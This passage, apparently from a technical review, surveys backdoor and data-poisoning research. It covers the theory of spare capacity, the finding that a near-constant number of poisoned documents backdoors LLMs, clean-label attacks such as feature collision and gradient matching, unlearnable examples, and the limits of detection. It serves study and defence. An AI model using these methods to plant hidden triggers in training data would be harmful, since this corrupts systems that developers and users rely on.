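As u rose from 0 to 1, the weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the trigger, so a penalty on large weights directly opposed the backdoor. A flexible radial classifier could learn the trigger without a comparable increase. In flexible classifiers, many of the training images that most influenced a prediction contained the trigger, while in inflexible ones they did not.

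The evidence for linear classifiers is less consistent. Their learning curves fell more slowly under strong regularisation (penalties and other limits on a model's flexibility), but one passage in the paper describes weak regularisation as favourable. The result for the radial kernel is therefore safer to rely on.

Even there, the favourable range depended on the attack, shrinking when a patch trigger was twice as wide or a faint pattern was more visible. An engineer who chooses the penalty without knowing the trigger can make an attack harder, but cannot tell from clean accuracy whether the penalty is strong enough.

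### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), turn this idea of spare flexibility into a theorem about classifiers with two labels. They start with a family of possible classifiers, such as all linear ones, and a correct classifier within it. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs such that, whichever label each group is given, some classifier in the family produces those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. The groups must therefore consist of inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data.

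In the MNIST digits, for example, the corner pixel is dark, so its weight has no effect on ordinary images. A linear classifier can therefore use that weight to give images with a bright corner pixel either label. If ordinary data vary in only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. For instance, if images with 784 pixels varied in only 700 directions, the capacity would be at least 84. A poisoner could then plant up to 84 backdoors with different triggers, provided the available triggers could reach the 84 unused directions.

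The capacity can also be zero. Manoj and Blum give the example of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through a fixed point inside a convex region that ordinary data fill completely. Turning the boundary to accommodate a trigger always changes the label of some ordinary inputs. Capacity therefore depends on the data as well as the model, which is one reason the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to vulnerability.

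A capacity of at least one for triggered inputs is both necessary and sufficient for a successful backdoor under the paper's definition. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ))/ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability of an unlucky sample. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear. Training looks for a classifier that fits the whole training set without error, and spare capacity guarantees that one exists. Any such classifier must also fit all the poisoned examples. If there are enough of those, learning theory implies that it gives the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs too. Extra clean examples do not weaken this argument, because the classifier still has to fit the poison.

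The theorem explains why the size of the clean dataset might not matter, but not why so few poisoned examples work in practice. For a network with millions of parameters, V is typically in the millions, so the formula would require more poisoned examples than most image collections have images. The theorem's definition of success is also strict, so zero capacity rules out a backdoor that fits every training example but may still allow one that causes a few errors. In the two-cluster example, the clean data varied in every direction, yet tilting the boundary still produced a backdoor and only slightly reduced clean accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover that example because the classes overlap, so no linear classifier could fit even the clean data perfectly.

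The paper also shows when limiting a classifier's weights makes poison detectable. Suppose that clean examples of both classes lie at least a distance γ from a linear boundary, and that the trigger moves an input by no more than γ. Training requires a score of at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, with a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. The trigger can then change a score by at most 1, so it can raise an input from −1 to 0 but not to the required +1. If the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within the weight limit fits them all, and the owner can detect the problem from the remaining loss. However, accidental labelling errors in real datasets can leave the same kind of loss.

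### Does the number or the share matter?

In the earlier penalty example, the outcome depended on the fraction of training examples that were poisoned, but in Manoj and Blum's theorem it depends on the number of poisoned examples. The classifier experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Cinà and colleagues cannot separate the two effects, because the training set stayed the same size and the number and fraction rose together. The largest experiments on this question used text generators, which learn to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

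Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models got more text. The training data included poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold difference.

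The larger models in these runs were also trained on more clean text. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poisoned examples. The researchers varied the amount of text for the two smaller models, but only from half to double the usual amount.

Their experiments with existing models separate the two better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model further on poisoned data mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

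"Near-constant" still allows for slow growth. In the formula the researchers fitted to the 8-billion-parameter model, the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned ones. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one summarizes the tested range but is a poor basis for predictions far beyond it.

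The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training procedure. With GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the training step size to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour and one training procedure.

The one-weight example suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the data. In that example, a tenth of the poison needs ten times as many training steps. If the clean data grow tenfold and the poison stays the same, one pass through the data provides about ten times as many steps, which makes up for the dilution. With a penalty on large weights, the share matters again once training has run long enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model for only one pass through the data, whereas image classifiers are often trained for a hundred or more,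 so the fine-tuning result may not carry over to classifiers unchanged.

The π^(−1/4) law for a learned feature is compatible with the finding but does not imply it. A phrase that never occurs in ordinary text may start out far stronger than necessary, in which case diluting the poisoned examples twentyfold would make little difference. But under the law, enough clean data would eventually make a constant number of poisoned examples ineffective.

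*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of text generators, found less constant results on a harder task. The researchers poisoned at most 0.1% of the general text used to train models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training. Its success rate rose with model size and fell sharply when the researchers reduced the share of poison. At the lowest share, the poison contained about as many tokens as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, but the unwanted action appeared on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may therefore be too small to produce a more complex behaviour that has to survive further training. The researchers used the same amount of text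 for every model, so this study does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share either.

### When clean data strengthen the trigger

In all these accounts, adding clean data either weakens the poison or makes little difference. Clarke and colleagues found that it can also produce a reliable backdoor where there would otherwise be none. They saw this in a digit classifier, but most of their experiments used text generators.

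In one experiment, researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but such data can still pass on traits to a second model that starts from the same parameters. The researchers trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

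Longer training does not explain the change, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of them poisoned, and was zero when all or none were. More poison can therefore weaken the backdoor if it replaces the clean examples that the model needs for comparison.

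In the poisoned data, the name Michael always occurs together with the task of listing numbers, like the patch and the low digits in the image experiment. The task shapes the whole request and response, while the name is a single word, so a small adjustment tied to the task has as much effect as a large one tied to the name. Training favours the small adjustment, which links the poisoned behaviour to the task. Ordinary questions that mention Michael don't ask for lists of numbers, so they don't reveal the association until the clean lists shift it to the name.

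Clean data must resemble the poison to provide this contrast. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German responses fell to zero. It was also zero in all nine settings where they removed the names from the data. The training method mattered too. A second language model learned the backdoor when trained with the usual method, which adapts the step size for each parameter. When the researchers used plain gradient descent on a small set of added parameters, the model never answered the trigger in German.

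The formula of Clarke and colleagues connects this effect with the question of number and share. As the amount of similar clean data grows without limit, the share of the behaviour that the trigger alone produces approaches

1/(1 + c/n_p)

where n_p is again the number of poisoned examples. With the same illustrative value of c as before, 1,500, this limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples, 0.77 for 5,000 and 0.97 for 50,000. Once contrast is plentiful, only the number of poisoned examples counts, much as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Contrast was never missing when those researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model. For every poisoned example, they included a similar request without the trigger and with the normal response.

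The formula does not cover very heavy dilution. With 100,000 clean lists, the first model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. When poisoned examples were so rare that an average training batch contained less than one, adding more clean data lowered the success rate again.

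## How a false feature is planted without a wrong label

In 2022, Yang and colleagues altered images but kept their correct labels, and training on a few of them produced only a weak association. When the label matches the content, as in the one-weight example, the trigger can hardly lower the loss, so its weight grows much more slowly than with a wrong label.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) compared poisoning with and without wrong labels in a real network. For the correctly labeled case, they added a black-and-white corner pattern only to CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the target class. Even with 1,250 such images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. With wrong labels, about 75 images were enough for a very effective attack.

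A poisoner may still prefer correct labels because wrong ones are easy to notice. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by loss. The set contained 100 poisoned images with wrong labels, and about 20 of them were among the 300 images with the highest loss. A person checking those 300 by hand would notice the wrong labels, but poisoned images with correct labels would pass the inspection.

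Researchers have found two ways around the problem. In one, the poisoner makes the content of the poisoned images harder for the model to use, which leaves a larger loss for the trigger to reduce. In the other, the poisoner uses no general trigger and instead changes the prediction for a single test image chosen in advance.

### Content that points to the wrong class

Before adding the trigger, Turner and colleagues changed each image slightly to make it harder to classify. In their more effective version, the altered image is the x′ that maximises

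L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and f a separately trained classifier. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a dog, so the label "dog" remains correct.

The one-weight example indicates how hard the content has to be. Let s be the number of points that the content of a poisoned image contributes to the target label. With the same poison fraction as before (0.01 of the whole set) and the weaker of the two penalties (λ = 0.0001), the trigger weight b settles where

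0.01 / (1 + e^(s + b)) = λb

| Content's score for the target label, s | Initial pull on the trigger weight | Final trigger weight b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 5.0 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 6.6 |

At test time, the trigger has to outweigh 4 points of content from another class, so b must exceed 4. Training on ordinary dog pictures leaves b far below 4, and training on pictures with no usable content leaves it slightly too low. The attack works only if the content of the poisoned image counts at least 0.8 points against the correct label, which means it has to look to the model like something other than a dog.

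Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern in their networks. Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images usually strengthened the attack, but heavy noise made it ineffective. Their other method, which used an image generator to blend each picture towards another class, also worked less well and produced blurry images. They suggest that a network trained on images without clear features learns to follow the trigger only when no other features are present. Changes that maximise the loss add features of a wrong class, so the network learns to follow the trigger even when other features indicate a different class.

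They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned images of cars during training. With the trigger, the loss was no higher than on clean images. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training, although the network classified ordinary test images well. The network had therefore relied mainly on the trigger to fit the poisoned images.

Altering 75 images, or 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set, produced a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly change. The trigger could also be much fainter in training than at test time. One version changed pixel values by only 16 out of 255 in the training images. Wherever this faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength pattern raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Flynn and colleagues' linear models behave the same way.

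Data augmentation made a trigger pattern in one corner of the image almost useless. When the pattern was placed in all four corners, it survived the crops and flips, and augmentation raised the attack's success rate. Turner and colleagues suspect that the extra variation makes the image content harder to fit, so the classifier relies more on the trigger.

### Selecting examples that are already hard

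A poisoner who can read the whole training set may not need to distort any examples, because some are already difficult to classify. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) tested this on face videos in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*. Their classifier labels each video as either a live person or a recording held up to the camera. The trigger is a slight flicker in the blue channel, and the target label is "live".

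They trained a substitute network and ranked the live training videos by its score for the "live" class. Then they put the trigger on the lowest-scoring videos. The table gives the results when 30% of the live class (123 of 410 videos) was poisoned and the strongest trigger was used at test time.

| How the poisoned videos were chosen | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.9% |
| Lowest scores for "live" | 79.2% |
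| Lowest scores, then altered to be even harder | 99.4% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 97.6% with the hard videos, and to 96.7% when they were also altered. The alteration follows Turner and colleagues' method and does not always help the attack. With 20% of the live class poisoned, it lowered the attack's success rate from 48.2% to 25.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the altered videos may rely on other features of the live class that the alteration did not suppress.

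The benefit of selection also depended on the network. With a different architecture and a weaker test trigger, the attack already succeeded 31% of the time using randomly selected videos, compared with 98% using the hard videos.

The paper describes the selected videos as close to the decision boundary. But ranking videos by lowest score puts any that the substitute network confidently misclassifies ahead of the borderline ones. The two groups may have different effects, since in the worked example the trigger gains most when the content strongly indicates another class.

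Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, compared them directly. They used film reviews from IMDB (22,500 for training), a smaller version of SST-2 (6,920 sentences) and comments labelled for hate speech (7,703). The trigger was an inserted word, an inserted sentence, a biblical style or a particular sentence structure. They poisoned 2% of each full training set, using only examples from the target class, and trained four kinds of model.

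A substitute model estimated the probability of the correct label for each candidate text. Averaged over all 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the success rate was 42.2% for texts chosen at random and 67.7% for those with the lowest probability. It was 55.2% for texts with a probability just above one half and 53.1% for those just below. Texts that the model gets badly wrong therefore helped more than borderline ones, as we would expect from the worked example.

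The size of the gain is uncertain because training probably failed in some of the runs behind these averages. In seven of the 48 combinations, the run with random selection or the run with the lowest-probability texts had a clean accuracy of exactly 86.0% on hate speech or 49.9% on SST-2. The same values recur with different triggers, and most of these runs had a success rate of zero. A model that gives every text the same label would produce this pattern. The averages without those seven combinations are as follows.

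| Dataset | Combinations left | Random selection | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 16 | 38% | 77% |
| SST-2 | 15 | 51% | 65% |
| Hate speech | 10 | 63% | 63% |
| All | 41 | 49% | 69% |

The overall gain shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 21, and on hate speech it disappears. The gain comes almost entirely from the three pretrained language models, whose average rises from 45% to 73%. For the fourth model, a small recurrent network trained from scratch, the average rises only from 58% to 61%. This is probably because a network trained from scratch can learn the trigger before it can interpret the reviews, so learning the trigger reduces the loss even on ordinary reviews.

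A model also gives some labels a low probability because they are wrong. If selection picks many of these mislabelled texts, part of its success comes from accidental dirty-label poison that was already in the dataset.

### Bending the boundary around one test image

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger at test time. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called feature collision, which makes a correctly labelled training image resemble the chosen test image in feature space.

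Let t be the chosen test image, for instance a particular fish, and x₀ an ordinary photograph of a dog. As before, φ(x) denotes the features that the network computes for an image x. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − x₀‖²

An attacker makes the poisoned image by minimizing a sum of two terms. The first brings the image's features close to those of a fish image, the second keeps its pixels close to those of a dog image, and β sets the balance between them. A person sees a dog and labels it correctly, but in feature space the image lies among the fish.

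The effect depends on which parts of the network training can change. In the first experiment, the features came from a large pretrained network and stayed fixed, so training could adjust only the final weights. For the network to classify the poisoned image as a dog, the boundary has to move past that image, and the chosen fish image lies at almost the same point. One poisoned image among about 1,800 was enough to get the chosen image misclassified in all 1,099 trials, each with a different chosen image. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

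The weight vector that defines the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, which is equivalent to adding a perpendicular component about 0.42 times as long as the original vector. Such a large turn can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged if the new component lies mostly in directions where clean features hardly vary. The classifier had many ways to make such a turn because it had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images. Shafahi and colleagues point out that it could therefore fit any set of labels exactly, so a 100% success rate should not be expected in general.

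A single poison image failed in the second experiment, which trained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network from pretrained parameters. Training adjusted the early layers until the poisoned frog image had the features of a frog again, while the target aeroplane image stayed near the other aeroplanes in feature space. The collision between the two images' features had exploited a flaw in how the network computed them, and the poison's correct label helped training to repair that flaw.

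To prevent this, the researchers made about 50 poisons from different images and blended a faint copy of the chosen image into each, at 30% opacity. With a bird as the chosen image and dogs as poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. The poisons had little in common except the faint bird, so their gradients reinforced each other on it. The chosen image in effect served as its own trigger, much as a red square does in other poisoned images.

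Even in the successful attacks, the final layer's weights turned by only fractions of a degree. The network's features changed instead, which moved the chosen image across an almost stationary boundary in feature space. In pixel space, the boundary did move, because the network now assigned a different label to the same image. A defender who compares only the final layers of two networks would miss this change.

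Images unlike the rest of their class were easier targets because few clean examples constrain the decision boundary around them. With 50 poisoned frog images, the attack succeeded on 70% of the aeroplane images that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

### Imitating the gradient of a wrong label

If a poisoner could add the chosen test image to the training set with the wrong label, each training step on that image would push the parameters towards misclassifying it. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) produced the same push with correctly labelled images.

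Let g_t be the gradient of the loss for the chosen image with the wrong label, and g_p the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels. Small changes to the pixels of the poisoned images alter g_p. The method searches for the changes that minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The expression is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Only their direction matters, because the size of the gradients varies greatly during training.

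The agreement matters because of how gradient descent works. If the whole training set produces the gradient g and the step size is α, one small step changes the loss for the wanted error by approximately

−α ‖g_t‖ ‖g‖ cos(angle between g_t and g)

As long as the cosine is positive, every sufficiently small step that improves the fit to the training data also makes the error the attacker wants more likely. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above some positive value from a certain point on, training approaches a point where g_t is zero. This is usually a minimum of the loss for the attacker's error, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the loss there is low enough to change the classifier's prediction.

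The proof assumes the alignment. The researchers optimise the poisons for the parameters of one finished clean network, but the owner's network passes through many other sets of parameters during training, so they measured the cosine as training progressed. In a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, it was positive at first and then turned negative, so further training worked against the error they wanted. In the poisoned network, it stayed positive to the end, even though most of each batch was clean.

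Gradient matching caused the intended error in 90% of trials on ResNet-18, using 500 poisoned images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) and changing each colour value by at most 16 steps. Feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of trials under the same conditions. On a shallower network, where both methods were allowed larger changes, feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of trials and gradient matching in 86.25%. The images poisoned by gradient matching lay among clean images of their class in feature space, not around the target image, so filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing.

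Gradient matching was also the first method to cause a chosen error in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, which has more than a million training images. Poisoning 0.05% of these images, with changes of at most 8 steps, succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18. In five runs against a commercial Google service whose network the researchers did not know, the attacker's chosen label ranked first once and in the top five every time. For these runs, the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training set and allowed changes of up to 32 steps.

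### How far success rates depend on the training setup

Many of these figures come from setups that suited the attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of 100 trials in the recreated setup. The rate fell to 51% when the owner used random crops and flips, as is usual in image training, and to 7% when the chosen image was mirrored at test time. The bend in the boundary was evidently so local that the mirror image fell outside it. This matters for physical objects because no two photographs of an object are quite the same.

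Some clean-label poison images were visibly distorted. With the original settings, feature collision could make a cat unrecognisable to a person, and a related method produced an extremely noisy image of an aeroplane.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested the attacks under the same conditions, with randomly chosen images and changes of at most 8 steps per colour value. In each CIFAR-10 test, the poison made up 1% of the whole training set. The table also includes Bullseye Polytope, a later form of feature collision that uses several poisons together.

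| Method | Recreated original setup | Only final layer trained, network known | Only final layer trained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Hard-to-classify images with a trigger | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Methods that rely on feature collision lose most of their effectiveness when the poisoner does not know the features or training can change them. Gradient matching remains more effective, but its success also depends on the network's architecture. In Geiping and colleagues' own runs on this benchmark, poisons made with a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture and 8% of the time on an older one, VGG11. Making poisons with several architectures at once raised the VGG11 success rate to 35%.

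The ranking changes with the dataset too. On TinyImageNet, with networks trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope reached 44% and gradient matching 32%.

The low figures for the trigger attack need a different explanation, because Turner and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch. The benchmark's limit of 8 steps applied to the patch in the training images, making the trigger half as strong as the faintest one in the 2019 experiments. The limit also restricted how much the images could be altered to make their content hard to classify. The 1% result shows that nearly invisible clean-label triggers are difficult to plant with this method, but it is little evidence about visible ones.

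Fixing the poison fraction at 1% of the whole training set did not make results comparable either. When the researchers varied the size of the training set at this fraction, success rates changed differently across attacks, so an attack with a higher success rate than another on a small dataset could have a lower one on a larger dataset.

### When every training image carries a pattern

An image's content can hinder the attack because it already predicts the label, which leaves the trigger little to add. But if every image in a class carries the trigger, the network can rely on the trigger instead of the content. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 images of the target class, the network relied on the trigger alone and misclassified the entire class whenever it was missing.

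Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, turned this failure into a way of protecting data. People who post photographs online might want to keep others from training on them. The researchers added a faint pattern to each image, with changes of at most 8 steps per colour value, so that a network could fit the label without learning anything about the content. The pattern δ and the network's parameters θ both minimise the same loss:

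minimise over θ and δ: average of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here the pattern makes the loss so low that almost no gradient remains for the content. Turner and colleagues did the opposite to their images, making the loss on the content as high as possible so that training would use the trigger.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of added pattern. All images of a class share the same class-wise pattern, which makes it a clean-label trigger on 100% of the training set. Sample-wise patterns differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from about 95% to 16.4% with class-wise patterns and 19.9% with sample-wise ones, compared with 10% for random guessing.

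Even random noise worked, though more slowly, if every image in a class had the same noise. The network learned useful content in the first 15 epochs and then lost it as it came to depend on the noise, so an owner could avoid the damage by stopping training early. The optimised patterns kept accuracy low from the start.

Including a small share of clean images undoes most of the effect on overall accuracy. When 80% of the training images carried class-wise patterns and 20% were clean, clean accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 84.3% after training on the clean 20% alone. The patterned images contributed little, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. The clean images have no pattern that predicts their labels, so the network can reduce its loss on them only by using their content.

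The protection therefore works best when it covers a whole class. When only the birds carried a pattern, the network misclassified most clean birds but still recognised everything else. In a face-recognition test with 10,575 people, 50 of whom had protected photographs, the network identified clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from everyone else.

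Adversarial training can also reduce the effect of the patterns. The owner changes each image slightly to raise its loss, and the network learns to classify it anyway. This disrupts faint patterns more than visible content. Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy then fell only to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that the patterns lower the ordinary training loss but not the adversarial training loss, and proposes patterns that minimise the adversarial training loss instead.

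### The dispute over why the patterns work

Class-wise patterns are easy to understand because each one is a fixed signal for a label. Sample-wise patterns are different for every image, so Huang and colleagues saw no explicit connection between pattern and label. They thought training ignored images whose loss was already low.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the patterns several methods add to images have a simple structure, although the optimisation was not designed to produce one. They removed the images, gave each pattern the label of its image and fitted a linear classifier to the patterns. It classified 100% of the training patterns correctly for four of the five sets and 91.5% for the fifth. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on the clean images. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs cannot fit arbitrary labels on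 50,000 examples, so the patterns must have had a simple structure.

This fits the preference for simple features described earlier. Yu and colleagues call such a simple but useless feature a shortcut.

They then tested whether separability alone is enough. They generated random patterns that clustered by class, without using images or a trained network, and scaled them down until they were hard to see. A ResNet-18 trained on images with these patterns was 13.5% accurate on clean images, lower than with Huang and colleagues' patterns. The random patterns took a few seconds to generate, compared with an hour or more for optimised ones.

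The paper concludes that linear separability is sufficient, but one of its experiments limits this claim. The successful patterns consisted of small uniform blocks. When separable patterns were instead generated pixel by pixel, and training used random crops and flips, clean accuracy stayed high. A network has to detect the pattern after cropping, and separability in the original pixels does not guarantee that it can.

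Equally separable patterns can do different amounts of damage. Linear classifiers fitted three of the optimised sets perfectly, yet clean accuracy after training on them ranged from 19.9% to 33.3%.

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues challenged the explanation more directly in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* They showed that a set of patterns can make data unlearnable even when a linear classifier cannot separate the patterns, so linear separability is not necessary. They also found that networks trained on such data do learn useful image features, and that reweighting those features can restore high accuracy on clean images.

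The second finding means that a network with low clean accuracy may still have features for snouts and ears. Its final weights may rely almost entirely on the pattern, which clean test images lack, so its scores on them are nearly arbitrary.

When Huang and colleagues protected every photograph in the face dataset, the network could hardly tell whether two clean photographs showed the same person. Its score fell from 0.998 to 0.532, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result does not rule out useful features, because the test compared all the features of the two photographs at their existing strength. Useful features could have been present but too weak to affect the comparison. Fitting new final weights on clean images is therefore the more informative test.

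## Whether a planted trigger differs from a natural spurious feature

A clean-label poisoned photograph shows a real dog, correctly labeled "dog", with a pattern that also appears in other dog photographs in the training set. Ordinary datasets contain such patterns too, for example when one photographer signs all the pictures of waterbirds. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is impossible to distinguish the two cases from the data without assumptions about what clean data look like.

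Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Statisticians in that field assume that most of the data come from a distribution of known form, such as a bell curve, which lets them calculate how unusual any other point is. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a picture with a rare property may be poisoned or just unusual.

To illustrate this, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a test image of something else then shifted the resulting models' predictions towards "cat". A photograph of a cat in a hat is odd but plausible, and its label is right, so it isn't clear why a detector should reject it. The researchers also found that pasting a tennis ball onto a test image made an ordinary ImageNet model, trained without poisoned data, predict "tennis ball".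 They cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes shifted the prediction towards "deer".

These cases don't support the argument equally well. An image with a tennis ball pasted into it contains a tennis ball, so the prediction is arguably correct and the feature is not spurious. Antlers are evidence that an animal is a deer, although a horse wearing them is still a horse. Only the hat is unrelated to the true label, and in that case the researchers had changed the training data. The water behind the waterbirds is a better example of a feature that is both natural and spurious.

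### How much one more example moves the margin

Since appearance could not define a trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues used its effect on training. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average margin of the given label on examples with φ, taken over models whose training set contained exactly k such examples and left out the one being tested. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A dirty-label poisoned photograph carries the target label, so g rises as models learn the trigger. The spurious score instead compares one model's output on an image with and without a pattern.

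To estimate the strength of the red square, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. Training one network took about 40 seconds, and the whole experiment took about a day on 16 graphics processors. The number of poisoned photographs in each half, k, averaged about 250 of the 500 and varied by chance, typically by about 11, so the experiment covered many values of k. The margin on poisoned photographs rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean ones did not change.

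This calculation requires knowing which photographs carry the feature. To compare features that nobody has identified, the researchers used a linear approximation:

margin on example z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all examples i in the training subset

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including example i changes the margin on z. A feature's strength is then approximately the average, over all z with the feature, of

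(mean weight from examples with the feature) − (mean weight from examples without it)

The subtraction is needed because all subsets are the same size, so an extra example with the feature replaces one without it.

Khaddaj and colleagues then assumed that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. Under this assumption, the poisoned examples are the group whose members most increase one another's margins. Because an exact search for that group would take too long, their program started from 1,000 random groups at each of ten sizes and swapped members as long as this strengthened that effect. It gave high scores to examples that appeared in many of the final groups.

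The researchers justify the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by pointing to the attack's success. The margin for the target label must be low without poison and high with all of it, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for a detector to single out the weaker one. This makes the assumption hard for a poisoner to evade, but the method looks for strong features whatever their origin. All eight of the main tests used poisoned data, so they show little about what the method would remove from a clean dataset.

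### Eight attacks and one saturated trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues tested four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. They first checked the assumption by using the true list of poisoned images to calculate how strongly the trigger affected each example. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% with guessing. The AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the eighth, a dirty-label attack on 5% of the whole training set.

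In that setting, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, give or take about 24. The networks had already learned the trigger so well that a few more or fewer made no difference to the margin. The curve g was flat in this range, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time. The pull on the trigger weight in the one-weight example fades in the same way. Training on random 30% subsets, with about 750 poisoned images each, made the margin depend on the number of poisoned images again and raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

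The flat curve shows a gap in the justification. A successful attack guarantees a large strength at some k, but not at the k that a chosen subset size produces. Another attack with the same poison fraction caused no such problem at 50%, so an owner cannot choose the subset size from the poison fraction alone.

The search for poisoned examples, which did not use the true list, was less accurate, with an AUROC between 74.4% and 95.5%. Still, when the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set (20% in the saturated setting) and retrained, the attack success rate fell from between 16% and 99% to at most 3.6% in every setting. Clean accuracy dropped by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, probably in part because many of the removed photographs were clean.

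### What the argument rules out

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a formal version of the claim. They gave the detector the entire training set and complete knowledge of the clean distribution. In return, it had to work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by at most a share β. If infinitely many different examples are possible, every such detector does no better than a coin toss against some pair. With M possible examples, keeping the error probability at or below α requires a training set of at least roughly

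√(β · M · ln(1/(2α)))

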